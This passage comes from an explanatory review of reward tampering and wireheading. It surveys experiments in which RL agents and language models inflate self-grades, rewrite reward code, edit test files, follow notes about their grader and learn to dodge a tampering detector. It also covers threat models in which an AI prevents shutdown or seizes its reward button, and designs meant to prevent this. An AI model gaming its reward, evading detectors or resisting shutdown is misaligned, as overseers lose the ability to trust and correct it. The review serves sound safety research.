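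Metoyer counted an agent as a farmer if it repeated a rewarded event more than five times in an episode, but an agent that has learned nothing also does this by wandering for 640 steps. Under this rule, all 20 agents in one of the settings with a reset counted as farmers. Metoyer therefore drew conclusions about farming only from agents without a reset.

### Needs chosen by a search

In the debate over Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, a commenter credited evolution with giving people drives that keep them from wireheading. A later experiment, reported in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), has some bearing on this, though only as a crude model. It used an evolution-like algorithm to choose the agents' rewards. Each candidate reward had its own settings for how much each of four events counted (a new view, a pick-up, a drop, and opening or closing something). The algorithm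 trained agents on each of 120 candidates and kept the settings that helped agents learn.

The chosen reward taught agents better than the task reward alone or a standard exploration bonus, on a task that the search had never used. The search had also never included a reset action. When Metoyer added one and trained new agents from scratch on DoorKey, their average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than with no added reward. Selecting the reward for usefulness gave no protection against an action that was not available during selection. Evolution worked for far longer, and on animals that could sometimes reach rewarding plants and poisons, so the drives it produced may have had more chance to adapt.

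### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested cases where tampering is the best policy. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in a sentence. The true score for a summary measured how far its words overlapped with those of a reference summary. Each training run used a simple policy-gradient method for 500 rounds.

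In the control condition, the model answered and its reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The "honest" and "selfgrade" conditions used the same prompts, so any extra grade inflation in "selfgrade" comes from the link between grade and reward.

Africa and Ting prove that in the third condition, the agent's optimal policy is to give itself a grade of 1. If an honest answer earns at most r on average, with r below 1, the agent gains at least 1 − r per round by manipulating the grade, however much it discounts the future. On summaries, Llama's true score under normal training was about 0.2, so the gain was around 0.8 per round.

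The models learned to inflate their grades. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score fell to about 0.05. Grade inflation, meaning the average grade minus the average true score, reached 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grades did not count toward the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Part of the 0.55 may come from the scoring method, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can therefore give a low score to a good summary in different words.

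Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this to suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that the model probably just kept a skill that training did not push it to lose, since a correct answer earned nothing extra in this condition.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model with its own grade raises the grade. This is weak evidence about the model's motive, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever text came before a high reward. The grades would have drifted towards full marks in the same way even if the model had never connected them with its reward.

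### Earlier experiments with snakes and blocks

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, modelled wireheading on drug addiction, using the computer game Snake. The snake moves around an 8 × 8 board and grows by one cell for each seed it eats. They added a "drug" that gave more reward than a seed but lengthened the snake by several cells, which makes the game harder. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation.

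A seed gave a reward of 20 and added one cell to the snake. In one version the drug gave 30 and added four cells, and in another it gave 120 and added eight. The snake starts with a length of 4, so it has 60 cells to fill. An agent that ate only seeds could score 1,200 before the board was full, while one that ate only drugs could score at most 450 in the first version and 900 in the second. The trained agents nevertheless ate slightly more drugs than seeds, and they scored worse than agents for which the drug did nothing.

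Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees addiction and wrote that the second version meets it. It doesn't, because the drug's reward would have to be more than 55 times a seed's, and it was 6 times. The result can still stand, since addiction may occur without the guarantee, but the experiment doesn't confirm the formula. Behzadan and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents may have settled too early on a mediocre strategy, which more exploration could fix. The experiment also isn't tampering in the strict sense, because the reward function rewards the drug by design.

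In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) built a simulated 3D world in which the agent's reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also pick up the blocks. Moving one block changes the reward until the next update, and moving the other changes every later reward as well.

They compared three ways of teaching the agent, each with feedback that passed through such blocks:

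- An agent that learned from reward went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.
- An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.
- An agent that received a rating of each possible action, and tried to raise only the next rating, collected apples until it happened to be beside a block. Then it picked the block up.

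The last agent had a short horizon. It would not cross a room to tamper, because the walk brought no immediate reward, but it tampered whenever a single action was enough. Kumar and colleagues describe these behaviours without giving rates. They also say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback intact, so the experiment measures how corrupted the signal is but not whether the agent meant to corrupt it.

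### Language models and the files that score them

In Anthropic's 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then tested them in a setting they had not been trained on, where they could edit the code of their own reward function. Some models rewrote the code, and Turner cites 8 such cases in 33,000 trials.

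*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that neither retraining the models not to game the easier tasks nor training them to be harmless removed the behaviour. It calls the sequence of training tasks artificial and leaves open whether models would tamper under ordinary conditions. A model that understood the file and pursued reward above all else would presumably have edited it far more often. Still, the result shows that an agent can tamper without ever having been rewarded for that act.

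Rates can be much higher when training rewards tampering. Redwood Research trained its two cheating models with a reward for any program that passed the tests, without checking how it passed. Højmark and colleagues report that both models learned to edit the test files. In the same study's tests designed to tempt o3, early and late snapshots taken during its reinforcement learning opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of cases. Reading the script is not tampering, but a model has to find its grader before it can alter it.

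Models also try to alter their graders after training, when their weights are frozen, at rates that depend heavily on the setting. When Atinafu and Cohen let agents work in a folder where they could edit anything, about half of the runs included an attempt to tamper with the evaluation code. Locking that code stopped the attempts and typically made runs 25% to 31% longer. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering jobs, 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models (1.3%) included an attempt to exploit the scoring. Tampering never raised a score there, because the checker used its own clean copy of the files. The two benchmarks differ in their models, tasks and definitions, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much locking helps.

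*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes a tomato-watering puzzle in which the agent can corrupt its own view of the world. Stepping on one square makes every tomato look watered, and the visible reward depends on how the tomatoes look. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that really are watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The prompts didn't mention any reward or goal, so a high visible reward can't show that a model was pursuing reward. The model may have just preferred a garden that looked watered, or misunderstood what the square did.

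### Choosing between reward and the task

Turner's first prediction concerns a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. None of the 2026 experiments described here offers exactly that choice to an agent that then receives the reward. The closest is in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post that follows the same o3 training run. The user asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and a note in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. The task is trivial, so a model that follows the note has not misjudged a difficult problem.

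Snapshots from later in the training run followed the note more often. They did so when the field was called "reward", and increasingly when it was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". A late snapshot would decode a note written in a deliberately obscure programming language to follow it. It sometimes followed the note even when the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned or warned it that a person would read its reasoning. In one case, the model concluded that the warning was probably a bluff. The released version of o3, which had further training, followed the note less often.

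Commenters on the post disagreed about what this shows. One thought that only a model close to wanting reward on the current task would fall for such an obvious trap, since a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid exposing itself. Another replied that a model with such a plan might still go for the reward, having correctly guessed that developers would not retrain it heavily over a toy example. This commenter concluded that nobody can yet tell which kind of model this is.

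In Højmark and colleagues' second test of honesty, a model can escape bad consequences only by falsifying a report to a regulator. As in the test with the broken promise, beliefs about the grader changed the late snapshot's behaviour much more than the early one's. But the same difficulty arises, because some models recognise tests of this kind. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. A reward-seeking model would do the same if it expected graders to reward loyalty to users.

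Evidence from inside a model can partly address this problem. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that weakening that representation's influence changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation influenced the model's answers even when the model wrote nothing about being graded.

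### Finding the lever, and wanting it

Byrnes predicts that an agent will take up tampering once it has tried tampering and received the reward, and some of these results fit that prediction. Early in training, with normalisation on, Metoyer's agents pressed the reset far more often than chance. After 200,000 steps they pressed it on 25% of steps with the slower-growing needs and on 71% with the faster-growing ones. The rates later fell to 6% and 27%. That fall is weak evidence against Byrnes's claim that wireheading is hard to leave, because a reset gives no reward until the needs have grown back, whereas a battery on the wire would give reward at every step. The self-graded models could always get reward by tampering, and their grades stayed high.

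In almost all of these experiments, the agent was bound to find the means of tampering. An untrained agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the reset every seven steps on average. The tidying robot, which shorted its exposed wire by accident once in 100,000 steps, would take about 14,000 times as long to discover tampering. A self-grading model has to write down a grade every round, and the blocks in *REALab* stand in the same room as the apples. These experiments test what happens after an agent has discovered tampering, and they leave out the discovery step, where Byrnes thinks the main protection lies.

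Aslanides's maze agent planned its tampering in advance, but with a world model that its programmer had supplied. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* reports a more natural case, in which models rewrote their reward function without any earlier experience of tampering, although they had already been rewarded for milder forms of gaming.

Metoyer's agents could use the reset from their first step, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent that had already mastered the door would ignore a reset that appeared later. Blocking predicts that it would, until it pressed the reset by accident. The o3 experiment suggests otherwise for a different kind of agent. Reading documents about the grader changed how often the late snapshot broke its promise, although reading them earned it no reward. If a model already acts on its beliefs about what its grader favors, learning a new fact about the grader can be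 enough to change its behavior.

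## Why a wireheading agent could be dangerous, and designs meant to prevent it

A robot that has connected a battery to its reward register has no reason to tidy anymore, so it may seem useless but harmless. People often compare a wireheading agent to someone on a drug who lies on the floor and plans nothing. Byrnes thinks this comparison is partly right for a brain-like AI, which uses reward and value to decide which thoughts to pursue. If the signal sticks at a very high level, the AI's planning breaks down.

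The danger comes before the agent wireheads, while it is still deciding what to do. At first, a plan to wirehead gets a high score. But an agent that thinks a little further will predict that people will notice, switch it off and repair the fault, which would end the reward. A plan that first prevents people from interfering therefore scores higher. The agent can still think clearly when it makes this plan, and Byrnes adds that it might build a second AI to guard it while it wireheads.

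The robot's earlier calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Over 1,000 steps, it expected a reward of 600 from tidying and only about 100 from the battery, because there was a 1% risk at each step that someone would switch it off. If the robot first spends 50 steps making the battery hard to find and remove, which cuts the risk to 0.01% a step, it expects about 897, so protecting the battery makes wireheading worthwhile.

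The argument applies only to an agent that plans, cares about later reward and can affect its chances of being stopped. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to meet all three conditions. Metoyer's nearly random agents posed no threat. A reader of *Reward button alignment* points out another difference from drug addiction: drugs usually make people less capable, whereas an AI becomes more capable as it collects a well-designed reward.

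### An agent that wants the button pressed

An agent can have the same reason to resist interference even if it doesn't want the reward signal. *Reward button alignment* considers what would happen if developers deliberately made an AI want them to press its reward button.

The developers would first let the AI learn a lot about the world. They would weaken or remove its other drives, such as curiosity, and then press its reward button a few times while it watched. After that, they could promise to press the button in return for work, and keep their promises so that the AI trusted them. Turner denies that trained agents inevitably want their reward button pressed. Byrnes sees no conflict with this, because he claims only that developers could produce this desire if they tried.

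Byrnes expects the plan to yield useful work for a time. In his example, a developer gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns this into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the developer waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for lawbreaking or other trickery. This takes no special skill at supervising AI, and the delay gives hidden problems time to surface. Byrnes admits that an AI able to earn $1 billion could probably also get at the button, so a smaller job, such as writing an app, may be more realistic.

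Developers could also ask the AI for a better way to align AI. It might produce a persuasive plan that doesn't work, and experts already disagree about which plans are good. Or it might find taking the button easier than solving the problem. Two copies of the AI could debate each plan in front of a human judge, but both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so they would have a reason to cooperate against the judge.

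Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because it works only until the AI can manipulate people or seize the button. He can't predict exactly what the AI would do then, because that depends on how its value function scores situations it has never experienced. It might force people to press the button repeatedly, let a robot press it, or build more buttons. He is confident that its goals would conflict in the long run with people holding power, since they could destroy the buttons. Protecting the wire would not help, because this AI never wanted to touch it.

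Some designs try to remove the agent's reason to tamper, and others change what it wants or make cooperation pay better than interference.

### Treating reward as evidence

In value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed, the agent treats reward only as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know. It starts with a probability for each possible utility function and updates these probabilities as it receives rewards.

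An agent that treats its reward signal as evidence of what is valuable, and takes that evidence at face value, still has reason to wirehead because it can manufacture the evidence. In one example, a chess program assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. Suppose the program considers losing on purpose and setting its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward fits only the hypothesis that losing is good, so the program expects to become certain of that hypothesis. It therefore scores the plan at 1, higher than a neutral position, which is worth 0 under both hypotheses.

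Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two forecasts. As before, B(r | s) is the agent's probability of receiving reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability, by its present beliefs about the utility function, that s is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The forecasts agree when the sensor works. In the rigged loss, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it 1/3, so the rule forbids the action.

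They prove that the value of any permitted action then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and possible utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

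Designers using this approach don't have to list every kind of tampering, but they do have to supply starting probabilities for the possible utility functions. Those probabilities must match the agent's reward forecasts whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to achieve this for a realistic agent. The agent must also produce forecasts that the rule can check, which an ordinary policy network may not do. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. In a toy test with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, a standard agent always chose a state that falsely reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent chose only among permitted states, and in most versions of the test the sensor worked in all of them.

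### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from a person's rating of the other. The person takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating.

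Suppose the tidying robot is equally likely to tidy or to short the wire. The person rates tidying 1 and shorting 0, but shorting adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that moment. If the robot asked about the action it was taking, tidying would score 1 and shorting 10. With decoupled approval, the robot asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asks about. Tidying therefore averages 1 + 5 = 6 and shorting 0 + 5 = 5, so the robot learns to tidy.

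The proof assumes that in any given state, tampering adds the same amount to every rating. A battery that fixes the register at 1 breaks this assumption. In the example, tidying would then get an average rating of 1 and shorting 0.5, which still favours tidying. But a robot that shorted the wire at every step would get a rating of 1 for everything and learn nothing.

An action that raises only its own rating, such as persuading the person that shorting the wire is a good idea, is a harder problem. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. The person must also judge actions accurately without seeing their results.

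Researchers tested the method in a simulated world where the agent can move the blocks that carry its feedback. The agent's task is to collect apples and unlock a door to reach a bigger one.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
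| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. The approval rows use a policy-gradient method; with Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering less, from 26% to 12%. Each result averages only two training runs. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the approval was more accurate than real developers could easily get.

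### Putting a price on tampering

The penalty in the table did not work, but Metoyer restored performance by penalising agents for each use of a reset. Metoyer's simulation counted every use exactly, whereas Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%.

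The detector missed no tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, and it ended 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent that trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

A penalty for tampering works only if the detector catches nearly every kind of tampering the agent can find. Otherwise, the penalty can train the agent to hide its tampering. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a penalty with decoupled approval, so that undetected tampering still gains the agent nothing.

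### Shortening the horizon

The robot protected its battery because its objective included reward hundreds of steps ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by training an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action. An overseer adds a second reward based on how useful the action seems for the future. The agent can still carry out long tasks, but it learns only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

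The tidying robot needs ten steps to short a wire inside the wall. Ordinary training would pass the reward for the last step back to the first, so the robot would learn to value unscrewing the panel. With MONA, an overseer would have to approve of unscrewing the panel as a step in itself, and a sensible overseer wouldn't.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An ordinary agent blocks the camera with one box, pushes the other into the hole, and then pushes in the first, collecting two rewards. An agent trained with MONA pushes in only one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original data for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to blocking the camera to collect two rewards in 91.5% of cases, and MONA never did.

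The approval must not depend on outcomes. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text.

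MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step, such as picking up a nearby block in *REALab*. An agent might also gain by misleading its overseer. Developers who use MONA give up strategies that no overseer would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they consider closer monitoring enough.

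Good approval is also hard to get. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera experiment with a trained model. The best version never used the camera trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, so undertraining could explain much of the gap.

### Changing what the agent can want

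Hiding the button, as in the earlier email example, should lead an AI to value its work instead of button presses. One reader hoped these values would be stable by the time the AI discovered the button, so that it would avoid the button to protect those values.

Byrnes argues that hiding the button may stop the AI from wanting presses without making it safe, because the reward still depends on what the person notices. The AI could learn to value seeming to complete its task, and to avoid getting caught instead of avoiding misbehaviour. It would then have reason to gather power where nobody was watching.

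In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Reward button alignment* quotes at length, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested rewarding an AI with secret number sequences that it could not forge. The sequences are keys to ciphers that the designers make before they create the AI and then build into its goals. The designers hand out keys steadily while the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. Setting a register to 1 would give the AI nothing, because it values only the real keys.

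Bostrom also makes the first key worth 99% of all the utility the AI can ever have, the second worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the keys, while cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next one. If the remaining utility is 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.98. The next key alone makes cooperating worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The margin is tiny, so small errors in the AI's estimates could reverse its choice.

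Bostrom acknowledges that the AI may also doubt that its operators will keep rewarding it. Byrnes adds that nobody currently knows how to give an AI a chosen utility function. He thinks developers could still train an AI to want the keys, much as they could train it to want button presses, but he considers the keys only slightly better than a button on a wall.

Developers might instead remove the desire for reward directly. Byrnes has a vague idea of using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to find the concept of reward in an agent's world model and disconnect it from the value function. A reader proposed leaving the reward signal out of the world model's inputs, which would work only until the agent looked at its own memory. Anthropic's experiment weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader suggests that developers can already influence such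 concepts to some extent.

The method assumes that developers can find every relevant concept. A robot that no longer valued "reward" might still value the pulse in the wire, and if it kept learning, the next accident with the drill could restore the link. Byrnes also notes that developers who could edit an AI's motives would hardly need the reward button. Their approach would be closer to his *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, and he says he doesn't know whether that would lead to a good future.

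### Giving the agent what it wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026) notes that some unwanted desires take very little to satisfy. Hunger can drive decent people to steal, but few people steal food when they can easily get it honestly. If an AI wants a high score, developers could promise it one for every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work.

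Developers set the payment by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble might give it a 99% chance of the easily provided thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral result. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. An AI whose desires are all easy to satisfy should then cooperate unless its chance of successfully taking control exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. If it is 90% confident that they will, that threshold is about 89%.

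The proposal fails if the AI distrusts the developers, is very confident of winning, or has ambitions they can't cheaply satisfy. Finding out what the AI wants is also hard. When a Redwood writer offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of payments in two trials, it chose a charity donation in one and rejected both options in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own.

The main trade-off is that once one of an AI's desires is satisfied, its other desires have more influence on its behavior. If an AI is mostly helpful but also wants high scores, guaranteed scores could free it to do careful work. But suppose that 90% of its motivation is a desire for reward and 10% is a desire for long-term power. Once it has its reward, little would keep it from seeking power except the fear of losing that reward. An AI whose desire for reward is satisfied might also work less hard.

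Promised rewards raise a further problem for an agent with continuous online learning. Redwood would let developers compute a training update from the promised reward without applying it to the model in use, but a brain-like robot has no such separation. If its register read 1 all day as a reward for good behaviour, the robot would also learn to value whatever it happened to be doing, as with the stuck register.

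Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes instead to train AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so even a misaligned one might accept modest pay rather than gamble on a rebellion.

### Which designs leave the socks under the bed

Protecting the reward channel does not stop a cleaning robot from hiding socks to make a room look tidy. Approval-based designs can help, because a person judges what the robot proposes to do as well as how the room looks afterwards. The other designs mostly protect the reward channel or change the agent's incentive to tamper with it.

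| Design | Effect on specification gaming |
|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | Leaves it in place, because the agent treats a fooled person's reward as good evidence |
| Decoupled approval | Reduces it only where the person understands and correctly judges the action |
| MONA | Removes the incentive for gaming that needs several steps, but leaves one-step gaming, such as hard-coding test answers |
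| Hiding the button | Leaves it in place and may teach the agent to look as if it has done the task |
| Cryptographic keys | Leave it in place, because operators still have to recognise good work |
| A price on tampering | Leaves it in place unless the price also covers gaming |
| Neutralising the reward concept | Leaves it in place, because the agent can still value the appearance of success |
| Satisfying cheap desires | May reduce gaming done to get reward, but not gaming from habit |
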